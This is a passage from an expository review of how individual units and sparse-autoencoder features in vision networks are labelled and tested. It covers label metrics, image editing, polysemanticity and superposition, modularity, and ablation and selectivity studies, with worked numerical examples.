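Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as necessary but not sufficient, and two metrics that pass them still have flaws. With Network Dissection's fixed threshold, IoU can rank "pitch" first for a unit whose strongest activity is all on grass. The other metric, cosine similarity, depends on the unit's average activation. If we add 1 to every activation of the perfect unit above, its cosine similarity with the right label falls from 1 to 0.06, even though the unit still separates the images equally well and its correlation with the label stays at 1.

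A metric that fails a check can still be useful. The team also tested how well each metric separated correct labels from incorrect ones on units whose concept is known, mostly in final layers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Precision did almost as well as IoU despite failing a check. The paper cautions that hidden units may behave differently.

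### Labels tested on generated images

Metrics that cover a unit's whole range of activity require checking every image for the concept, which takes a lot of work. A shortcut is to generate pictures of the concept and record the unit's response. *LINE* does this with a language model that proposes a label and an image generator that draws five pictures of it. The label's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another label, and the process runs for ten rounds.

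This shortcut favours narrow labels. Evaluators compare pictures generated from the prompt "dog" with ordinary photographs, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some of those photographs also contain dogs. The concept list is therefore missing labels, and evaluators end up using metrics that ignore missing labels, such as the mean activation difference.

In one of *LINE*'s examples, the label seems to cover only part of the unit's range. The unit is in a ResNet-50 trained on places. Among the labels in the starting list, "pool table" scored 0.88, "dumbbell" 0.72 and "barbell" 0.62. The language model then proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the label. It is a better description than "pool table", but it leaves out pool tables, which activated the unit more than dumbbells did. An attempt to cover both, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66. The paper acknowledges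 that the search concentrates too heavily on the highest-scoring path and misses a unit's other responses.

Results for 600 units suggest that the problem is general. In 95% of cases, pictures generated from *LINE*'s labels activated the unit more than a random photograph did. But when the team used SigLIP to score how well each photograph in a dataset matched the label, the scores had an average correlation of only 0.047 with the unit's activations. The three rival methods did no better, at 0.024 to 0.041. SigLIP's scores are a noisy measure of whether a concept is present, so the labels probably fit better than this. The effect of the ten rounds of refinement is stronger evidence. Compared with using the best label on the starting list, refinement raised the success rate of the generated pictures from 90% to 95%, but raised the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047.

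### Removing the named object

*LINE* also tests whether the object named in a label causes the unit's activity. It takes photographs that strongly activate the unit and prompts an image-editing model to remove the object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Activation fell to nearly zero for one unit labelled "volcano" and another labelled "steam train". Removing or altering a barometer reduced the activation of a "barometer" unit.

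These examples are better evidence than correlation, because the edited photograph keeps most of the surroundings. A unit that responded to railway tracks should have stayed active after the train disappeared. But the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object, and sometimes changed other parts of the image. In one of six photographs for another unit, activation rose after the edit. The edited image could also have a different resolution from the original, which the team found could lower activations artificially when they edited more images. The edits therefore need checking by eye. A useful control would remove another object of the same size, using the same editing model and resolution, and compare the two drops in activation.

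Even perfectly removing an object from an image would not show that a label has the right scope. If we remove the dog from a photograph and the pet unit stops responding, the result fits both "animal" and "dog". To tell the labels apart, we would have to add other animals to images. A bear pasted into an empty garden should activate the unit if "animal" is right, and a cat should leave it inactive if "dog" is right.

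### Erasing a concept inside the network

Removing an object from a photograph leaves a gap that something has to fill. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by instead erasing the concept from the network's embedding, the list of numbers that its last layers turn into a class. They use CLIP's text encoder to find a direction for each concept. They then translate the embedding into CLIP's space, remove the concept there, translate the result back and check whether the predicted class changes.

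Erasing a concept has side effects here too. Suppose "forest" is the direction (1, 0), "countryside" is (0.6, 0.8) and the embedding is (3, 4). The embedding's strength is 3 along "forest" and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along "countryside". Removing the forest part leaves (0, 4), which also lowers "countryside" to 3.2. The paper's own method keeps the other concepts at their original strength, which here gives (0, 6.25). This embedding is 25% longer than the original, and the network may never have produced anything like it from a real photograph.

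The results depend on the erasure method. Canizales and colleagues tried three methods, one of which rebuilds the embedding from a small number of concepts before erasing any. In VGG-19, the rebuilding alone often changed the prediction, much as a change of resolution can lower a unit's activation before the removed object has any effect. Some explanations were also strange, such as "fairy" and "coal", which were among the most widely applicable for CLIP's classification of satellite images as annual crops.

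When erasure works, it tests something different from what *LINE* tests. For some photographs of ships, erasing every listed concept except "harbour" preserved the prediction. This is evidence about what the classification depends on, but it concerns the whole embedding and does not identify a unit that represents "harbour".

### Units driven by something missing

Removing things from top-activating images cannot show that a unit is active because something is absent, since the absent thing is not there to remove. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation.

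They demonstrate this with a tiny network trained to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. Every image has 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red and blue, and half of the images also have one green pixel. The network learned one channel for red and blue and another for green. Its output unit for "no green pixel" has a positive weight from the first channel and a negative weight from the second, so in simplified form it computes

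$$z = w_r r - w_g g$$

where *r* and *g* are the activations of the two channels. With ten coloured pixels and made-up weights of *w<sub>r</sub>* = 0.1 and *w<sub>g</sub>* = 3, the output is 1 without a green pixel and −2 with one.

The patches that activate this unit most show red and blue pixels, so a person would probably call it a "red and blue" unit. That label correctly describes what excites the unit, but it misses what separates the two classes. Both have the same range of red and blue pixels and differ only in the green pixel, which appears only in the patches that activate the unit *least*.

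Computing a score over the whole range would help, because it would show the unit's strong negative correlation with green pixels. But a labelling method that picks the highest-scoring concept will never pick green. Many methods also record activations after the network has replaced negative totals with zero, so a patch that suppresses the unit gives the same recorded value as one that merely fails to activate it. Olah and colleagues recognised their unit that detects the absence of colour partly from its negative weights.

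Hesse and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary networks. For each channel in the last convolutional layer, they took the 100 images that activate it most, pasted a patch 48 pixels wide into a corner of each, and measured the average activation.

| Patch added | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that activates the channel most | 3.88 | 0.25 |
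| One that activates the channel least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

They also found that patches showing the concepts that follow NOT in Mu and Andreas's compositional labels lowered activation in VGG-19 no more than random patches did (2.51 against 2.53 on the same channels). In those labels, NOT means that the unit's active regions lie outside the concept, which doesn't necessarily mean that the concept suppresses the unit.

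The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG-19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. This is less surprising given that activation is measured as an average over the map, including negative values. A patch chosen for its very low response will therefore lower the average of almost any channel.

Image patches that suppress a channel can still be informative. One ResNet-50 channel that matters for recognising Border Collies responded least to patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed. The researchers suggest that such channels help to separate similar classes, although they chose the clearest three of eight patches for each illustrated example.

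They also checked whether suppression affects predictions. In each correctly classified image, they pasted eight patches that suppress the image's most important channel. The predicted class changed 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. However, the patches can also change the prediction by adding evidence for another class, as a patch of a Leonberger does for "Leonberger". When activations were allowed to fall but not to rise, the predicted class changed 8.2% of the time with the suppressing patches and 3.5% with random ones. Suppression seems to affect predictions, but much less than the first result suggests.

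Overlooking absences can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. A standard correction stopped the network from using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. The network still used a missing patch as evidence of a malignant one, and recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when the team added patches to them. Correcting for the missing patch as well raised this to 43%.

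### The same activations with a different role

Adding and removing things can establish what activates or suppresses a unit. But suppose someone reverses the sign of every weight from the pet unit to later layers. Wherever the unit's response to pets counted as evidence for a class, it now counts as evidence against it. The unit's activation on every photographed, edited or generated image stays the same, so all 18 metrics would give the same scores, and so would any removal or patch test that measures only the unit's response.

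Oikarinen and colleagues think an ideal account of a unit would cover both what activates it and how it affects the output, possibly with a different description for each. The patches show only what activates the Border Collie channel. To learn whether the network uses the channel to tell the two breeds apart, an experimenter would have to change the channel itself and see whether the network starts to confuse the breeds.

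## Units that respond to several unrelated things

Some units respond to several unrelated things, so no single label fits them. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in layer 4e of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The label "cat" leaves out the cars, and a word broad enough for all three would also cover many images that don't activate the unit. Such units are called polysemantic, and they contradict premise 3, that a unit has one role.

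Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the unit responds to a layout shared by cats and cars, such as the similar placement of eyes in a face and headlights on a car. The images synthesised for the unit show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate patterns. Synthesised images can mislead, but the cat legs are also evidence against a shared layout, because they have nothing like eyes or headlights. A simple further test would be to draw two discs above a horizontal bar and see whether the unit responds.

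### Invariance, distributed coding and superposition

A unit can respond to very different images and still have one meaning. Another InceptionV1 unit responds to dog heads from any angle. Earlier layers detect left-facing and right-facing heads in separate groups of units that inhibit each other, and this unit responds to either. The two views share few pixels, but both are evidence for the same breeds, so merging them is a useful form of invariance. A unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is different, because these are evidence for different classes and later layers have to tell them apart again.

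In distributed coding, many units together represent one thing. These units need not be polysemantic, since a hundred of them could jointly represent cars and nothing else. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share units.

Olah and colleagues found an apparent case of superposition in InceptionV1. One layer has a clear car unit, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such unit, and the car signal goes to several units that mostly detect dogs. The network mixes cars with dogs even though it had already separated them. Olah and colleagues think this saves units, and that it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

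### Three features in two units

A layer of two units can show how this works. Give each of three features a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$d_{\text{cat}} = (0.87,\ 0.5) \qquad d_{\text{car}} = (-0.87,\ 0.5) \qquad d_{\text{lawn}} = (0,\ -1)$$

The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the features in the image. A later layer estimates how much of each feature is present. For "cat", it multiplies each of the two units' activities by the matching component of the cat direction, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

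| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat estimate | Car estimate | Lawn estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat beside a car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cat on a lawn | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 responds equally to cats and cars. If the probe dataset has 100 images of each thing alone, "cat" covers half of the images that activate the unit, for an IoU of 0.5. "Car" also scores 0.5, so a labelling method would choose between them arbitrarily and be wrong about 100 images either way. "Cat or car" scores 1 on this dataset, but it wrongly implies that a cat on a lawn will activate the unit.

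The later layer finds the right features in every case except the last. A layer can therefore be useful to the network even if nobody can give its units accurate one-word labels.

Rotating the three directions together does not solve the problem, because at least two features still affect each unit. For a unit to depend on only one feature, the directions of the other two would both have to be at right angles to its axis. In a plane, that would put them on the same line, and no two of these three directions share a line. If the cat direction lies along unit 1's axis, cats give 1 and cars and lawns each give −0.5. A car beside a cat would then halve the response, but the top-activating images would all show cats without cars or lawns, so "cat" would look like a perfect label.

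Averaging an image statistic can hide the fact that a unit responds to unrelated things. Suppose the 100 patches that activate a unit most are 50 cat faces with a high-frequency energy of 0.6 and 50 car fronts with 0.2. The average is 0.4, which describes neither group. A brick wall with a value of 0.4 would match the average but might not activate the unit at all.

Plotting all 100 values would show the two groups with almost no extra work. But a unit that responds only to dog heads can also produce two groups, one for sharp close-ups and one for blurred, distant heads, and a unit that responds to two unrelated things would produce a single group if their values were similar.

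### Splitting a unit by its inputs

PURE, a method from Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, divides a unit according to which earlier units activate it. The method takes the 100 images that activate unit *k* most. For each image, it estimates how much every unit *i* in the layer below contributed:

$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here *A<sub>i</sub>* is the earlier unit's activation, and the second factor is how much a small change in *A<sub>i</sub>* affects *A<sub>k</sub>*. The method then groups images with similar contributions into clusters and treats each cluster as a "virtual" unit.

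For example, suppose a unit's activation is twice that of a fur unit plus twice that of a metal unit. The activation is 6 both for an image of a boar, with 3 for fur and 0 for metal, and for an image of a lipstick, with 0 for fur and 3 for metal. But the contributions from the fur and metal units are (6, 0) for the boar and (0, 6) for the lipstick.

Dreyer and colleagues studied the penultimate layer of three ResNets. Their clustering method split what one ResNet-50 unit responds to into lipsticks and boars. It split another unit's responses into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird wings, which could count as one meaning. The method always returns as many groups as the user requests, so a split alone is not evidence that a unit is polysemantic. The team used CLIP to measure the distance between the groups and distinguish polysemantic units from those with one meaning.

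By the same measure, PURE separated images better than an earlier method that clusters the activity of the whole layer. The earlier method also picks up things that have nothing to do with the unit. For example, aeroplanes and boats elsewhere in the picture affected its results for a unit that responded to vegetation on the horizon. Dreyer and colleagues did not test the new units with human raters or ablation.

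A more basic limitation is that the virtual units, though activated by different things, all affect the output through the same weights. ResNet's classifier multiplies the original unit's average activation by one fixed weight per class. If the weight for "wild boar" is positive, a lipstick that activates the unit also raises the boar score, and other units have to offset the increase. PURE can therefore improve the description of what activates a unit, but it does not split the unit's effect on the output into separate roles.

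### Replacing units with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder goes further and replaces the layer's units with a new, usually larger set. A feature, in this context, is one of these new units. If *x* is the layer's activity, a common version computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + c\big) \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b$$

where *f* holds the feature activations and *x̂* is the reconstructed activity. Training adjusts the weight matrices *W<sub>e</sub>* and *W<sub>d</sub>* and the constants *b* and *c* to bring *x̂* close to *x* while keeping most features at zero. Each column of *W<sub>d</sub>* gives one feature's direction in the original layer. In the two-unit example, three features with the cat, car and lawn directions would reconstruct any image of a single thing exactly.

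Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained such autoencoders on CLIP and proposed a score for how far a unit has a single meaning. Let *a<sub>n</sub>* be the unit's activation on image *n*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let *s<sub>nm</sub>* be the similarity of images *n* and *m* according to DINOv2, a separate vision model. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity of all pairs, weighted by activation:

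$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

(The paper prints the number of pairs as the divisor, but a rarely active unit can only reach the reported scores if the divisor is the total weight.)

The best original unit in each of five CLIP layers scored 0.01. The best autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the autoencoder was no wider than the layer, and 1.00 when it was 64 times as wide. In 1,000 questions, people saw the top 16 images for two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority chose the higher-scoring unit 79% of the time, rising from 56% when the two scores were nearly equal to 94% when they were very different.

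But some of the gap between units and features probably comes from how the score treats negative values. Suppose a unit gives 1 for ten pictures of parrots, 0 for 989 other images and −1 for one image. Rescaling turns the 989 zeros into 0.5, so pairs of unrelated images get nearly all the weight. If each pair of parrot pictures has a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair has 0, the score is about 0.0003. A feature with the same responses, except 0 in place of the −1, scores 0.9. CLIP's original units take negative values and the features do not, so a unit and a feature could have equally focused top-activating images and still get very different scores.

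The score is also an average, so a unit that responds to unrelated things can score the same as one that responds to a single broad category. If half of a unit's images show cats and half show cars, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them, the score is about 0.5. A unit whose images show assorted mammals, with a similarity of 0.5 between each pair, would also score 0.5.

Autoencoders with cleaner features also reproduce less of the model's activity. In one setup, the autoencoder reproduced only 67% of the variation in CLIP's activity. Allowing more features to be active at once raised this to 75% but lowered the scores. Labels on the features don't describe the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

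### Cleaner or better tested?

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, checked whether the monosemanticity score differs between trained and untrained autoencoders. The average score over all features barely changed, even when random numbers replaced the activations. The score was designed for single features, so averaging it is somewhat unfair, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high average as proof that an autoencoder has learned real concepts.

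Another problem, raised in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), is that some image models give all pictures similar vectors. Any two images then look alike, so the monosemanticity score depends on which model measures the similarity. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) still uses the score as its main measure of interpretability.

Klotz and colleagues proposed a stricter test based on edited images. They used an image generator to make pairs that differ in one property, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and removed failed edits by hand. They matched up to three features to each property using ordinary annotated photographs, then checked whether those features switched on or off as expected in the edited pairs. The score is

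$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each Δ is the share of pairs in which the matched features switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. Suppose the belly changes from plain to striped in 100 pairs. The "striped" features switch on in 60 and off in 5, and the "plain" features switch on in 10 and off in 50. The score is 0.55 − (−0.40) = 0.95, out of a possible 2.

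Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero, so the test detects something that training produces. The test also showed that a good match to annotations can be misleading. For one type of autoencoder trained on birds, making it larger improved the match up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. With more features to choose from, it is easier to find one that merely correlates with a property.

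Features with almost identical top-activating images can also have different meanings. *From Activation to Intervention* gives an example in which one feature tracks whether a pattern is present and another tracks how dense it is. The paper tested explanations of 1,000 features per setting by asking a language model which of two similar-looking photographs would activate a feature more. The table gives the accuracy for DINOv3 features, and guessing would give 50%.

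| Evidence given to the model | Bird photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top-activating images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top-activating and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus pictures showing the effect of changing the feature | 74.8% | 76.2% |

For birds, adding weakly activating images, which are easier to obtain, helped much more than adding the interventions. Even with all the evidence, the model was wrong about a quarter of the time. The interventions were also imprecise. When the researchers changed a feature in the image patches, reconstructed the picture and measured the feature again, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

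Other experiments come closer to testing a feature's role by changing the feature and observing the model's output. Pach and colleagues connected an autoencoder to LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. As they raised a "pencil" feature while LLaVA wrote a love poem about a blank white image, the poem gradually became about pencils. They also fixed each of 1,000 features at a high value and asked LLaVA to describe the image in one word. The word's similarity to the feature's top-activating images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Mismatched pairs average 0.185 and correct pairs average 0.283.

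This shows that the features can influence the output in ways that fit their labels. It does not show how much LLaVA relies on the pencil feature when an image contains a pencil, because the team imposed the same high value on every part of the image. Their suppression examples are more relevant to that question. Lowering the "knife" feature made LLaVA omit the knives in a photograph but still mention the strawberries.

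Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use the blank-image method to produce the labels themselves in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. They increase a feature's activation while the model processes a white image and prompt it to describe the image, so nothing else in a photograph can influence the label.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) suppress features and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen feature changes. In their examples, suppressing "sand" or "grass" changed how a read-out labelled those areas but not the rest of the scene.

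A feature needs checking both on pictures chosen to test it and on the dataset images that activate it most. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A search of DINOv2 found a feature that responded to the same Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps.

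Researchers have tested some sparse autoencoder features better than most original units, by editing images and changing the features directly. The features are better tested because of these experiments, not because they come from a sparse autoencoder. The usual score mainly measures how clean the features look.

### Functions that no single unit carries

A network could also keep two functions separate even if every unit takes part in both. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla look for separation between functions at three levels. At the unit level, each function has its own units. At the orthogonal level, the functions separate after a rotation of the layer's activity. At the linear level, they separate after a more general reversible transformation, which can also stretch and skew the activity. Functions that are separate at one level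 are also separate at the levels after it.

The method learns a matrix *Q* that turns the activity *h* into *Qh* and divides the result into a part for function A, a part for function B and a remainder. To test the division, the researchers set one part to zero, transform the activity back and let the network continue. They look for a double dissociation, in which removing A's part impairs only A and removing B's part impairs only B. Neuroscientists use the same standard for patients with damage to different brain areas. The strength of the dissociation is

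$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\ 0\big)$$

where the selective drops (sel) are the accuracy lost on the intended tasks and the collateral drops (col) are the accuracy lost on the other ones.

In the networks trained to report either motion or colour, removing the single most predictive axis had almost no effect. Removing larger parts found at the linear level gave these average results.

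| Part removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The selective drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points and the collateral drops are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index calculated from these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. Units and rotations gave index values near zero. The remainder mattered to both tasks, so not all of the network's computation was split between the two parts.

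The most striking result comes from a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step and feeds its own activity back in. It had 256 units and learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared one task that required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with another that required picking the stronger of two stimuli. They first measured how much each unit's activity varied during each task:

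$$\mathrm{FTV} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_A - \mathrm{Var}_B}{\mathrm{Var}_A + \mathrm{Var}_B}$$

They called a unit specialised if this value was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning that its activity varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other.

In a network whose units used the tanh function, which keeps activations between −1 and 1, 30% of the units met this standard. But ablating units chosen by this statistic gave a dissociation of 0.00, because the collateral damage was at least as large as the intended damage. Searching for a better assignment of units gave 0.08, a rotation gave 0.37 and a linear transformation gave 0.47. A unit's apparent specialisation was therefore a poor guide to its role in the network, although the two functions were partly separate.

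The controls make it unlikely that the transformation was flexible enough to create a separation that was not there. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the index never exceeded about 0.05, even with the best settings. In the motion and colour networks, random transformations with the same amount of stretching gave an index of 0.001, and transformations trained on shuffled answers gave 0.01.

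### Content and style in vision models

Saha and colleagues then looked in vision models for separate parts for content and style. They repainted 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles and trained *Q* so that images of the same scene were close together in one part and images in the same style were close together in the other. The test set had 100 new scenes, each in 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style.

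The style and content ratios are based on each image's 99 nearest neighbours within each part. The style ratio is the number of same-style neighbours in the style part divided by the number in the content part. The content ratio is the equivalent for scenes. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The table compares Swin-Base, a vision transformer, with ResNet-50.

| Transformation | Swin-Base: style | Swin-Base: content | ResNet-50: style | ResNet-50: content |
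|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units only reassigned | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Linear | 16.08 | 5.26 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

Swin-Base's individual units hardly separate content from style, but the two can be separated well using its activity as a whole. Training on shuffled labels brought the ratios back to about 1, so the separation was not simply an artifact of the method. The other ResNets also gave weak results, which matters because much of the work on labelling units uses ResNet-50.

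The paper's abstract describes the vision result as a dissociation under ablation, but the vision experiments measure which images are neighbours. They show that an observer can read content from one part and style from the other, but not that Swin-Base uses the two parts separately. The motion and colour networks show how much the information an observer can read from a network can differ from the information the network uses. A direct test would remove the content part and check whether object recognition fails while texture judgements stay intact, then remove the style part and check for the opposite result. The paper's discussion lists this kind of test as a next step.

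Linear separation also doesn't resolve superposition. Two units provide only two independent directions, so no reversible transformation can separate cats, cars and lawns into three independent parts. In the earlier example, removing the cat direction from an image of a car reduces the car estimate from 1 to 0.75. A sparse autoencoder can avoid this reduction because its cat feature is already zero for the car, so setting it to zero changes nothing.

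### Units that do have one meaning

Polysemantic units are a good reason to check premise 3, but not to assume it always fails. Dreyer and colleagues also found ResNet-50 units whose images formed one clear group, such as lines or coral. The curve detectors have passed unusually thorough tests, and single channels did better than random mixtures in Network Dissection's rotation test. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments, people could usually tell which of two photographs activated a unit strongly. Most of this evidence concerns strong activations, though, so a second meaning that appears only at moderate activations could easily go unnoticed.

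Saha and colleagues also found that the easily computed statistic worked when they trained the same recurrent network with softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU function used in InceptionV1, VGG and ResNet. This time 74% of the units looked specialised, and ablating units chosen by the statistic gave a dissociation of 0.59, which a rotation raised only to 0.73.

The difference was partly visible in the distribution of the statistic, whose values formed two distinct groups in the softplus network, one for each task, but a single broad hump around zero in the tanh network. If the same pattern held in vision models, researchers could use the distribution of a selectivity score to judge where labels on single units are likely to be reliable. They would first need to test this on networks that classify photographs, using ablation to check the labels.

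## Whether ablation confirms the labels

Generated pictures, edited photographs and agreement scores all test what activates a unit. To test premise 4, that the network uses the unit for what it responds to, researchers have to change the unit itself. Most have studied units labelled with a class, such as "dog", because the prediction is easy to check. Removing the dog units should make the network worse at recognising dogs.

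### An index of class selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, scored units with an index adapted from neuroscience. They averaged each unit's activation over all the images of each class. If μ<sub>max</sub> is the highest of these averages and μ<sub>−max</sub> is the unit's average over all the other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

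The index is 0 if the unit has the same average activation for every class and 1 if it is active for only one class. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The table compares this unit with two other made-up units in a network with ten classes.

| Unit | Average for top class | Average for the others | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers dogs but responds to everything | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
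| Responds equally to five classes and not at all to the rest | 6 | 2.67 | 0.38 |
| Responds only to dogs, and very faintly | 0.02 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second unit has the lowest score, even though it provides useful information by dividing the classes cleanly into two halves. The third has a perfect score, but its activity is so faint that it may barely affect later layers.

### Selective units that hardly mattered

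Morcos and colleagues studied a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was 0.095 in the digit network. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, so removing more selective units tended to increase error less. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

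Depth probably accounts for some of the negative correlation. Selectivity rose from layer to layer, and removing early units did more damage, so pooling the layers makes selective units look unimportant. But when the team analyzed each layer separately, they still found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones. The index's low score for units that respond to several classes does not explain the correlation, because the team got similar results with mutual information, which counts information about many classes.

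Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or images synthesised to activate them, may be misleading. They noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes, so their result may not apply to units that respond to a feature such as a colour or a texture. They also measured damage to the network's overall performance, which is a poor way to find the role of a unit selective for dogs.

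### Damage confined to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet-18, which they had trained on ImageNet and on a dataset of 365 kinds of places. They measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately because, with 365 classes, a drop of 50 percentage points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 50 / 365 = 0.14 points.

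When a unit that responded to beds was removed from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, overall accuracy on places fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by at least 10 points.

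The largest of 365 losses will usually be above zero even for a direction that has no special role, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activity at random, removed one direction of the rotated activity, and rotated it back. Removing a single unit caused a larger loss in its worst-affected class than removing a random direction did. This extends the rotation test in Network Dissection, which showed only that single channels match nameable concepts better than mixtures of channels do.

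Ablating more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but reduced accuracy more on the worst-affected class. The two studies are compatible because a selective unit matters a great deal to a few classes but can affect average accuracy less than a unit that contributes a little to many classes.

The study also includes one of the most direct tests of premise 4, predicting a unit's role from statistics of its activity. The researchers trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting points. Using three of the copies, they trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal, based on the unit's IoU scores with about 1,200 concepts. When they tested the classifier on the other two copies, its predictions were correct for 38.67% of units. Random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time, and always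 guessing the most common answer would do somewhat better.

This is good evidence that the statistics behind a label carry information about a unit's role. It also suggests that researchers could save computation by ablating units in a few networks and then predicting roles in similar ones. But the classifier was wrong about most units, though some of its errors may have been near misses, such as "hotel room" for "bedroom". It also had to learn from earlier ablations which concepts go with which classes. Concept scores were right for only three more of the 512 test units than class selectivity, which was right for 38.08%.

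### Training a network to be less selective

To find out whether a network needs to learn selective units at all, which ablation cannot show, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training. They added the average selectivity of the network's units to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \text{mean selectivity}$$

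A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Penalizing selectivity (α = −1) reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, the network was about as accurate as the ordinary one. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength, down to about 25% for ResNet-18 at α = 5. This would make sense if the reward discourages units that respond to features many classes share, such as fur or wheels.

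A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selective signals from single channels to mixtures of channels. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the most selective mixtures. The selectivity of these mixtures also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Mixtures of channels near the output therefore still carried information about single classes.

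These results show that a network's accuracy doesn't depend on class selectivity. They are much weaker evidence about what selective units do in a network trained without the penalty. A network trained with the penalty may recognise bedrooms through a hundred weakly selective channels, while AlexNet still loses 15 points on bedrooms when its bed unit is removed. The training experiment therefore doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues.

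### Selective and active

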